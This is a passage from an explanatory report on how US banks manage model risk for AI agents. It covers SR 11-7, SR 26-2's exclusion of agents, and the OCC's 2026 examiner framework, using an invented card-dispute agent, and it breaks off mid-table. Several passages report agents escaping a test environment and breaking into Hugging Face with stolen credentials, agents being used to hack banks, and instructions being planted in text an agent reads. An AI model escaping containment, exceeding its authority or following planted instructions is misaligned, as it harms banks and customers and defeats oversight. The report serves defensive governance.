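# Model risk management for AI agents in banks and other institutions

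## How banks manage model risk, and what an AI agent changes

In a bank, a model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as how likely a borrower is to default, what a bond is worth, or how much a trading desk might lose in a day. Banks use these estimates to make loans, set prices and limit their positions. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. To manage this risk, banks list their models, test and approve them, monitor them in use, document how they work, and have people who did not build them look for faults.

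Banks developed that routine for formulas that give a number to a person. Financial firms now also run AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out using software tools, with limited human direction. Controls have lagged behind use, at least among asset managers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, examined 75 large American money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings and found that only 24 reported a formal governance policy. In their LinkedIn poll, 88% of respondents reported having no working framework for agents, but the respondents were self-selected.

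### A credit score and the ways it loses money

The credit score is the most familiar bank model, and in its classic form it is a table of points. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote in 2007 for its bank examiners, describes how it works. Each possible answer to a question about an applicant, such as how long they have lived at their present address or how much debt they have, earns a number of points. The points add up to the score. The bank lends to applicants at or above a chosen cut-off and turns away the rest, though it may have a person review applicants within a band of scores.

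A credit score by itself only ranks people by risk. To estimate how many borrowers with a given score will default, lenders often start with a chart from a credit bureau. In an FDIC example, the chart predicts that one in twenty accounts at a certain score will go bad, but at the bank itself five in twenty do. A bank that set its interest rates by the chart would have five times as many bad accounts as it had planned for, and it would find out slowly because defaults take months to appear.

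A credit score can be wrong even when the formula behind it is sound. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, put test code into the server that ran its scoring models. Until 8 April, the software calculated date-based items, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. CFPB (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's consent order, reports that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Lenders may have offered thousands of them worse terms.

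A model can be misused even if it contains no errors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, warned in a bulletin, OCC (1997), against applying scores to products and customers they weren't designed for. A scorecard built on people with clean credit records is a poor guide to subprime borrowers. People may also change their behavior in response to a model. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, examined subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 and packaged for investors. As lenders sold more loans to investors, they had more reason to pick borrowers who looked good on the information investors saw, even when other facts suggested a weaker borrower. The earlier statistical link between that information and default stopped holding.

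In January 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase switched to a new version of its value-at-risk model. Value-at-risk estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days, and banks use it to limit positions. According to Treasury & Risk's *Dimon Grilled on Risk Model* (2012), the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told a Senate committee that the switch "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take". The bank went back to the old model, but the trades cost it at least 6.2 billion dollars. It is unclear how much of that loss was due to the new model, and Dimon conceded only that it might have contributed.

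### The guidance of 2011

American supervisors set out the practice in April 2011 in a text known as SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026, and a footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes AI agents from its scope. Most of the 2011 vocabulary survives, and people who write about agents in banks still use it.

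The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates, using theory from mathematics, statistics, economics or finance. One part of the model supplies data and assumptions, another does the calculation, and a third puts the result into a form the business can use. The inputs can be expert judgements, as long as the output is a number. A credit-scoring system fits this definition easily, but a system that produces a letter or a payment fits it badly, which makes the guidance harder to apply to AI agents.

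The two agencies traced model risk to errors in a model, anywhere from its theory to its computer code, and to the use of a sound model for something it does not suit. Their remedy for both was effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has little incentive to find faults, one who cannot follow the mathematics will miss them, and one whom the business can safely ignore will not get them fixed. The amount of review a model should get depends on its materiality, meaning how much the bank has at stake in it.

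### A scorecard from development to periodic review

When a bank builds a new credit card scorecard, the developers start with a statement of purpose and a sample of past applicants. The FDIC's rule of thumb is that the sample should include at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" accounts include those 90 days or more behind on payments. The rejected applicants have no repayment record with the bank, so the developers must guess how they would have done, a step known as reject inference. They then narrow what may be hundreds of characteristics to a small group that predicts default, drop any that the law forbids, such as race, and use statistical methods to assign points to the rest.

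Before launch, the scorecard goes to validators who had no part in building it. They examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They ask whether the sample resembles the people who will apply, and why the developers chose these variables over others. They also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and checking that the score moves about as much as it should. An unexpectedly large jump suggests that the model is unstable. Finally, they score accounts that the developers had set aside, to check whether the scorecard still separates good borrowers from bad ones.

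If the scorecard has serious deficiencies, the bank should stop the launch or tightly restrict the model's use until they are fixed. Otherwise the bank approves the scorecard and enters it in its model inventory. The entry records the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible, when it was last updated and how long the bank expects it to stay valid. The model also needs documentation detailed enough for someone who has never seen it to understand how it works and what its limits are.

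Ongoing monitoring begins on the day of launch. Staff check that the incoming data are complete, that only approved people can alter the code and that a log records every change. Controls like these might have caught the Equifax error early. Staff also benchmark the model by comparing its scores with those of another model, and they count overrides, which are decisions where a loan officer goes against the score. If officers overrule a model often, or if their overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

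Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what borrowers later did. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by their chance of serious delinquency within 24 months, so a full back-test of those forecasts takes about that long. Until then, the bank relies on early-warning measures. If the results do not show delinquency falling as scores rise, the bank can move the cut-off, recalibrate the scorecard or build a new one. After a material change, the validators review the scorecard again. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year, even if nothing seemed wrong.

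### How an AI agent works

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe an agent as a model in a loop with tools. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. The following invented example shows how the loop works.

A bank runs a dispute agent for card payments. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the transaction, and may grant a provisional credit of up to $500 without approval. A provisional credit returns the money to the customer's account while the bank investigates. The agent passes everything else to staff. It handles 20,000 cases a month and the average credit is $120, so if every case ended in a credit, the total would be $2.4 million a month.

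Suppose a customer writes that a hotel has charged her 84 dollars twice. The software around the agent assembles a text that starts with the bank's instructions, which cover the agent's purpose, rules and limits, followed by her complaint. It sends this text to a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to continue a text piece by piece. The bank typically rents the language model from an outside developer. The language model responds with a tool call, a request in a fixed format, for the card's recent transactions. Because the language model has no direct access to the database, ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text.

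The longer text then goes back to the language model. The next call fetches the bank's written policy on duplicate charges. This retrieved data affects what the agent does next, although it was in neither the instructions nor the complaint. Another call credits the 84 dollars, and another sends the customer a letter. The growing text serves as the agent's memory within the case, and some agents also keep notes from one case to the next. A stopping rule ends the run when the case is closed or handed to staff, or when the agent reaches its step limit.

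If the 500-dollar limit is only in the language model's instructions, it holds as long as the model follows them. If the bank builds the limit into the payment software, that software rejects any larger credit, whatever the language model produces.

### The assumptions that an agent breaks

Much of the 2011 practice carries over. Nagaraj and Lee think the organisational side transfers almost intact: the register, the review of design, and the separation of builders, risk staff and auditors. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) is more critical of the register, because an agent's inputs, outputs and validation status can all change while it runs. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since nobody proposes doing without a list of agents, and Sriram Nagaraj co-wrote both. The tests are a bigger problem because they rely on several assumptions.

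Sensitivity analysis assumes that a model returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. A scorecard always does, and a neural network, though it may be far harder to understand, normally gives the same applicant the same score until it is retrained. A language model usually picks each next word with some randomness, and in an agent an early pick affects every later step. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that identical requests can lead an agent to use different tools in a different order. In one run the dispute agent credits the 84 dollars, while in another it first checks the hotel's refunds, finds that the money has already been returned, and closes the case without a credit. Reducing the randomness only partly helps, because complaints arrive as free text and a small change in wording can lead the agent to take different steps. A validator who has watched a thousand runs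 therefore knows only the sequences of steps that occurred in those runs.

Back-testing compares a model's output with a known outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The dispute agent's credits can be checked in a similar way, since the bank's investigation should eventually show whether the charge was wrong and the credit justified. But the agent also makes many smaller choices during a run, such as which transaction to look up and what to tell the customer, and no later event shows whether each of these was right. A credit can turn out to be correct even though the agent looked at the wrong charge. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that an agent's reasoning may change while its final outputs stay the same, and a bank that monitors only outputs would miss the change.

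This assumption was never secure, even for scorecards. Lenders can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they estimate it, a practice called reject inference. Past outcomes also predict future ones only while people behave as before, and the mortgage lenders that Rajan and colleagues studied changed their behavior. Nagaraj and Lee expect the problem to be worse for agents, because some of the people who interact with them are attackers who adapt to each new control, for instance by planting instructions in text that the agent will process.

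Periodic review assumes that the version under review is the version in use, an assumption that machine learning had already weakened. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical trading signal that retrains every month, under controls that depend on consistent behaviour between validations. In that case the firm does the retraining itself and knows when it happens. The provider of a language model, however, can update it on its own schedule, so an agent that passed validation yesterday may be running on a different model today. A manager who rewrites one line of the agent's instructions also changes the agent, perhaps without thinking of it as a model change. So does anyone who edits the policy document that the agent retrieves. A contract for a fixed version of the language model removes part of the problem until the provider retires that version. With one review a year, the dispute agent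 would handle 240,000 cases between reviews.

Validators need access to a model's design to judge its conceptual soundness. Banks that bought scores from vendors often lacked that access, since some vendors would not share key formulas or code. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told such banks to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the product, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Complex machine learning later produced models that a bank could own outright but not interpret. When a bank rents a language model, it lacks access to the design and also cannot interpret the model. The 2011 remedies work less well here, because sensitivity analysis needs a fixed function and benchmarking needs outputs that can be compared directly. However, the bank can see all the other parts of the agent. It wrote the instructions, chose the tools and set the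 permissions, and validators can examine all of these closely. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recast the review of conceptual soundness as a review of the agent's architecture and the limits around it.

The last assumption is that a person stands between the output and the action. The 2011 guidance discusses at length reports for decision makers, who were expected to read an estimate, note its range and then decide. There was usually time to review a bad estimate and reverse course before it caused a loss. An agent's action takes effect directly, so Nagaraj and Lee would judge an error by how irreversible and far-reaching it is. The bank can reverse a mistaken credit of 84 dollars, but it cannot take back a letter that discloses another customer's transactions.

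Automated lending had already reduced human involvement. Where software approves every applicant above the cut-off, nobody reads the score, and the FDIC told its examiners that skipping validation was riskier at banks that relied on the score alone. But such software can only approve, decline or refer an applicant, while an agent chooses its own sequence of actions using the tools it has. For credits above 500 dollars, the bank in the example keeps a human in the loop, who approves each action in advance. Below that amount there is at most a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. With no loan officer to overrule the output on these smaller credits, the bank also loses overrides as a source of evidence.

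## The United States guidance of 2026, which leaves AI agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC, together with the FDIC, replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies kept the main ideas of 2011, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but applied them to fewer banks and tools and gave much less detail. They also withdrew several older documents, including the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk and the 1997 bulletin that warned against using credit scores on the wrong customers, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

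### Which banks and which models

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies on many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. The 2011 guidance had no size threshold at first, but the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank's size gives a fair idea of how many models it has built but little idea of how powerful its agents are, because a bank with $5 billion in assets can rent the same language model as one with $500 billion.

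The definition of a model is narrower too. A model still has to produce a quantitative estimate, but the method must now be "complex". *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also points out that methods based only on "mathematical" theories no longer count. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

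A credit scorecard is almost certainly still a model, because statistical methods set its points, even though the last step is only addition. The software that rejects any provisional credit above 500 dollars applies a fixed rule, so it is not a model. That limit is the dispute agent's most dependable safeguard, and it would fall outside SR 26-2 even if the agencies had never mentioned AI.

### Inherent risk, exposure and purpose

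In 2011 the agencies told banks to consider materiality but, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, gave them no method for assessing it. The 2026 guidance provides a method based on inherent risk, exposure and purpose. A bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions it needs and the weakness of its data. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks ranks above one that does neither. Exposure and purpose together make up materiality, and the bank judges overall model risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality. The agencies supply no formula or weights.

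Suppose a bank uses a complicated neural network to choose which customers receive a brochure. The model's inherent risk is high, but the result matters little. The bank may classify the model as immaterial, list it, and monitor its performance and any change that would make it more important. A simple scorecard used for a $3 billion card portfolio has lower inherent risk but needs much stricter oversight. A model for a small portfolio also needs much stricter oversight if the bank relies on it to meet a regulatory requirement, because either exposure or purpose can make a model material.

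A bank could apply this method to its agents. The dispute agent's exposure is at most $2.4 million a month in credits, its purpose is serious because US law requires banks to investigate disputed charges, and its inherent risk is high. The method's weakness is that it measures exposure by portfolio size, which counts the credits but not the harm that a letter to the wrong customer can do.

### Validators, vendors and enforcement

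In the 2011 guidance, the agencies discussed validators' independence at length and suggested, for example, tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. In 2026 they wrote that good validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Effective challenge still requires "sufficient independence", and banks should still look out for conflicts of interest between developers and validators. But a bank can now put both groups in one department and argue that the review is still rigorous. That may help a bank with few people who understand agents. It also makes an examiner's job harder, because judging the rigor of a review takes more expertise than checking an organization chart.

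The guidance also drops the yearly review. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or monitors the model more closely. PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026) lists steps that the agencies no longer mention explicitly, including approval and change management. Orrick adds to the list of omissions the detailed passages on checking computer code and analyzing overrides. Large banks have had routines for all of this since 2011 and will probably keep them for their scorecards. But a bank that consults SR 26-2 for ideas about agents will find little on controlling changes, which is where agents differ most from scorecards.

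For models bought from vendors, the agencies used to expect evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, and a contingency plan in case the vendor failed or withdrew it. They now describe sound practice as understanding the vendor's model, monitoring it, comparing its output with real outcomes and documenting any customization. They acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. The guidance no longer mentions a contingency plan, but Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully before dropping theirs. That advice applies to a bank whose agents all run on a single vendor's language model.

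SR 26-2 does not cover the rented language model, so its vendor provisions do not apply. The agencies' separate guidance on third parties does apply, because it covers a bank's relationships with outside firms in general. The agencies are now rewriting that guidance. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments on the draft are due by 16 December 2026 and that the final version, also non-binding, will replace the existing text.

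SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under footnote 1, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner could act if a poorly managed credit scorecard had led a bank into unsafe lending.

The legal status of the 2011 guidance was less clear. It was formally non-binding, yet the agencies tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations". In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, which the Federal Reserve had never done with SR 11-7. It defines a rule broadly enough to include many statements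 of policy. GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that the letter was a rule because it set out expectations for banks' future conduct and had a substantial effect on them.

GAO's decision was about Congress's right to review SR 11-7, and it gave examiners no new power to enforce the guidance. GAO called the guidance non-binding and held that this made no difference to the question before it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece on the 2026 text, overstates the finding by citing it as showing that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation" regardless of its label.

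### What footnote 3 excludes

The agencies exclude AI agents in a footnote to the definition of a model. They place generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, and agentic AI outside the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices guide the choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. They also confirm that the principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

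The guidance does not define "generative" or "agentic", so it is unclear whether some tools are in scope. To sort complaints by type, a bank could train a small classifier on past complaints to give each type a probability. It could also prompt a language model to output the type of each complaint. Both tools do the same job, but the classifier is probably in scope and the language model is not.

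The problem is more serious in lending. A bank could have a language model read a loan application and estimate the applicant's chance of default. Because the result is a quantitative estimate, the method might well count as a model if the footnote didn't exclude it. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a language model therefore takes the lending decision out of SR 26-2, even though the same loans depend on it and the inherent risk has gone up. The footnote changes less for an agent that makes payments and writes letters, since such an agent fitted even the 2011 definition badly.

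Under the footnote's third sentence, the excluded tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general, and Sullivan & Cromwell read it the same way. Each bank has to decide for itself what those expectations require of an agent, including the tests, the reviewers and the frequency of review.

### An agent that uses a credit score

Suppose that before the dispute agent grants a provisional credit, it checks the credit score that the bank already uses for lending. A provisional credit resembles a short loan, because the bank takes the money back if the customer's claim fails and may lose it if the account is empty by then. The guidance covers the score but not the agent.

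The score's validators still have work to do, because the bank built the score to predict default on loans and disputed payments are a new use. When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the Federal Reserve and OCC regard it as sound practice to consider further analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls.

Suppose the score is accurate but the agent misuses it. It treats 640 as a good score when the bank's cut-off is 680, or it retrieves the score of another customer with the same name. The agencies write that even a sound model can carry high risk if it is "misapplied or misused", so this is misuse of a model the guidance covers. It is equally a failure of an agent the guidance leaves out, and the agencies do not say which description should prevail. Validators would test how the agent uses the score if the error counts as model misuse, but could test only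 the score itself if it counts as an agent failure. Treating it as model misuse seems better, since misuse was one of the two main causes of model risk in the 2011 guidance and the agencies have kept it.

Data can also flow from the agent to the model. An agent might read applicants' pay slips and enter their income into the scorecard. Input quality is part of a model's inherent risk, so the scorecard's validators have to test how often the agent misreads pay slips, even though the guidance excludes the agent.

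SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider model risk in aggregate. Models may depend on one another, share data or assumptions, or fail together for a common reason. The guidance does not count agents as models, so this provision does not cover a chain in which one agent passes its work to the next. American Banker's opinion piece warns about such chains specifically, since a bad decision by one agent becomes the next one's input. The provision also does not cover ten agents running on the same rented language model, although one update by the provider could alter all ten at once.

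A bank can still count an agent toward aggregate risk as a common factor, because the agencies include "any other factors" that could affect several models at once. If the agent that reads pay slips supplies data to the scorecards for credit cards, car loans and mortgages, a fault in it would distort all three. The bank can count the agent only if it has recorded which models take data from which agents.

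### The argument over the exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a reason for the exclusion besides novelty and rapid change. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said supervisors had expanded the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it "in unintended ways". She expects banks' other risk management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI without holding back innovation.

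The novelty of AI agents is a good reason to leave out detailed tests, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker reason to leave out principles, which make up almost all of SR 26-2. The principle that competent, independent people should review a tool before much depends on it will not soon be out of date. Bowman's point about overreach partly answers this argument, since examiners can turn a principle into a checklist. But the agencies had already dealt with that danger by ruling out criticism for non-compliance, so it is hard to see how including agents would have harmed the banks.

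The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. Seven months earlier, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, had made a more careful case for removing the old framework. It warned of category errors, in which a bank or supervisor decides that AI is "close enough" to a model, a piece of software or an outside service and manages it as one. The failure of some standard tests on agents supports this view. For example, a bank could run a standard sensitivity analysis on its dispute agent, complete all the paperwork and learn very little. But the warning also applies to what the agencies left in place, because a bank without model risk guidance for agents is likely to use its controls for software and outside services instead.

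Critics of the exclusion accept that the old framework suited agents poorly. American Banker's opinion piece objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement, even though examiners will still ask how a bank monitors its agents and who challenges them. A second American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that banks are still obliged to address the risks. The gap matters more if agents do important work, and in the spring of 2026 the OCC reported that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely "for material financial decisions", according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

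One practical option is to keep using the old framework. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, advises banks to bring their higher-risk AI into their existing programs for validation, monitoring, change management and documentation. Where the framework fits poorly, for instance because outputs vary or a vendor keeps updating its model, the bank should document the gap and the control that compensates for it. With this approach, the bank keeps the parts of the 2011 practice that carry over to agents and must acknowledge where the tests fail. But each bank will find its own gaps and invent its own controls, so examiners will have no common standard for comparing them.

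Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, is less worried about the missing rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Footnote 1 gives his position some legal support, since the power to act against unsafe practices does not depend on what counts as a model. But examiners may not use those tools. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies in October 2026 to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

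In a letter to Congress dated 23 September 2026, a group of 26 attorneys general led by Letitia James of New York called for immediate federal regulation of AI. They wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). They were responding mainly to a July break-in at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had escaped a testing environment and entered the repository with stolen credentials.

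Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance. The two do take opposite approaches, but the letter's demands are aimed at AI developers, while the guidance is for banks. The demands listed in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) include federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents and no override of state laws. None deals with how a bank should validate an agent. Federal testing could still help banks indirectly by producing evidence about rented language models that banks cannot collect themselves.

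### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites banks and others to submit evidence but imposes no rules. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described it as a plan, and as of early December 2026 the agencies do not appear to have published it. On 13 November they extended a separate consultation, on managing risk from outside firms (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

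Joint guidance on agents is probably far off, because the agencies would first have to issue the request, collect the answers and decide whether to act on them. Meanwhile, British and Canadian supervisors have brought AI under their rules for models, and in November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI.

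## How American bank examiners assess AI agents

American examiners were asking banks about AI well before anyone had written guidance for them on it. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising it in every routine examination, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), a Quartz article based on a Reuters report with three unnamed sources. Examiners asked questions in writing and in person, mainly to gather facts, and did not require particular practices. They pressed hardest on higher-risk work such as lending, verifying customers' identities and sanctions screening.

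### The questions examiners asked in 2026

Many of the June questions were about control. Examiners asked what technical limits a bank places on its AI systems, how people review the output, and whether the bank has a kill switch to shut a system down in an emergency. They also asked which staff may step in when a system fails, and whether the bank has a written backup plan.

For the dispute agent, the first questions are easy to answer if the bank has built the 500-dollar limit into its payment software. The question about the backup plan is harder. The agent handles about 670 cases a day. If a person needs 20 minutes per dispute, switching the agent off creates about 220 hours of work a day, enough for 28 people, and a bank that no longer employs those people can hardly use its kill switch.

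Examiners also asked whether AI vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to the bank's, and how the bank would disentangle itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised. They paid particular attention to data boundaries, because an AI tool may retrieve information it has no authority to use, or draw conclusions from it. Improper conclusions are harder to prevent. For example, the dispute agent could infer that a customer is ill from card payments it is allowed to read and mention the illness in a letter, which database access controls would not catch.

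By October the questions had widened. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defense, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the article's sources feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Recent reasons for concern included the break-in at Hugging Face and a statement by the security company CrowdStrike that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent, along with Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks. American banks were also giving their own agents more freedom. Tolomia notes that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in late 2026 that work for hours without human intervention.

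Examiners judged the answers by extending their existing tools for model risk, vendors and consumer protection to agents. They had no common standard for agents, so two examiners could reach different conclusions from the same answer.

### The OCC's framework and its legal status

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a common supervisory framework for evaluating banks' use of AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions to customer service. The OCC issued the framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-54. Schroeder (2026) reported it for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

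The title is misleading to anyone who knows "superintelligence" from AI research, where it means AI far beyond human ability. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence, including customer service chatbots, together with "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. It cites Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October.

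The OCC explains in a footnote that SR 26-2 already applies to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic tools, which SR 26-2 leaves out. SR 26-2 is guidance for banks, while the OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

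Banks will probably do so anyway. Schroeder observes that they typically comply closely with such guidance even though it lacks the force of a rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider, so banks have good reason to read it before an examination. Close compliance could make practice at national banks more uniform. It could also recreate the problem Bowman described, in which examiners and banks treat suggestions as requirements.

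The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. If the dispute agent credits the wrong account, that is an operational risk, and if it misses a legal deadline, that is a compliance risk. Banks do not need a separate "risk appetite" for SI, a statement of how much of this risk the board will accept, although Morrison Foerster's summary lists one among the things a board may adopt. Using the existing categories avoids a second bureaucracy. But the OCC also says banks need not add up SI risk across the bank, so ten agents that run on one rented language model might appear as ten small operational risks in ten departments. The best remedy available is a suggestion that a bank's internal reports may cover concentrations.

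The framework has sixteen components, each covering an area of control. The OCC groups them into six pillars, and two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, each come under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
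| Control | What prevents unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; model risk management; human oversight, in or on the loop; compliance; privacy; data governance |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight, in or on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
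| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

### Consequences count for more than sophistication

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify its agents by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight, and by the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much of the deciding and acting software has taken over from people. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

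If SR 26-2 covered the two, their ranking would be reversed, because it includes complexity in inherent risk and excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

A large practical advantage of the OCC's approach is that an examiner can find out what an agent's credentials allow without understanding the language model inside it, which even the bank can't fully explain. A list of permissions also stays meaningful when a vendor releases a new model. The principle also justifies doing less where little can go wrong. Bowman made that case in July, arguing for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*.

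However, a capable agent may be able to do more than the bank has permitted. Nobody had authorized OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and a simple rules-based program would not have found a way in. An agent's sophistication therefore affects the consequences of failure, and a bank that looks only at granted permissions will rank the risk of its most capable agents too low. The drafting tool may also be riskier than it looks, because if a loan committee approves its memos without reading them, the tool is in effect making the loans.

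### What the bank permits the agent to do

Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may write down what an agent should and should not be used for. Morrison Foerster's summary of this component also covers who or what may start the agent, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may link these limits to the agent's owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and backup arrangements.

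Such a statement might say that the dispute agent handles disputed card payments and does not advise on loans, and that a customer's complaint or a staff member can start it. It might let the agent read the complaining customer's card transactions and the bank's dispute policy, credit up to 500 dollars, write to that customer, and close the case or hand it to staff. If every case ended in an average credit, the agent would pay out about 80,000 dollars a day, so the bank might suspend it automatically once a day's credits pass 120,000 dollars.

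An examiner could check whether software enforces each limit in this statement or whether the bank relies on the language model to follow its instructions. For example, if the agent's database access covers every customer's transactions and only its instructions restrict it to those of the customer who complained, the agent can reach more data than the statement permits.

The clause on who may start the agent needs more care than it might seem to. The resilience arrangements the OCC has in mind include those for outside agents that deal with the bank through its ordinary channels. For example, a customer's AI agent could file dozens of disputes in a minute, each worded slightly differently. If the bank wrote "a customer's complaint" in the clause with a person in mind, it has to decide whether disputes filed by an AI agent count.

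"Material change" is the vaguest part. A higher credit limit is surely material, but a vendor's update to the language model may change the agent's behavior more, and the bank may learn of the update afterwards. A sensible bank would treat any such update as material until tests show otherwise.

### Classifying the dispute agent, with and without its authority

The OCC gives an illustrative method for placing agents in risk tiers, which determine how strictly a bank controls them. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors for assessing an individual use. The table applies these factors to the current dispute agent and to a version that can recommend a credit but not grant one.

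| Factor | With authority to credit $500 | Without that authority |
|---|---|---|
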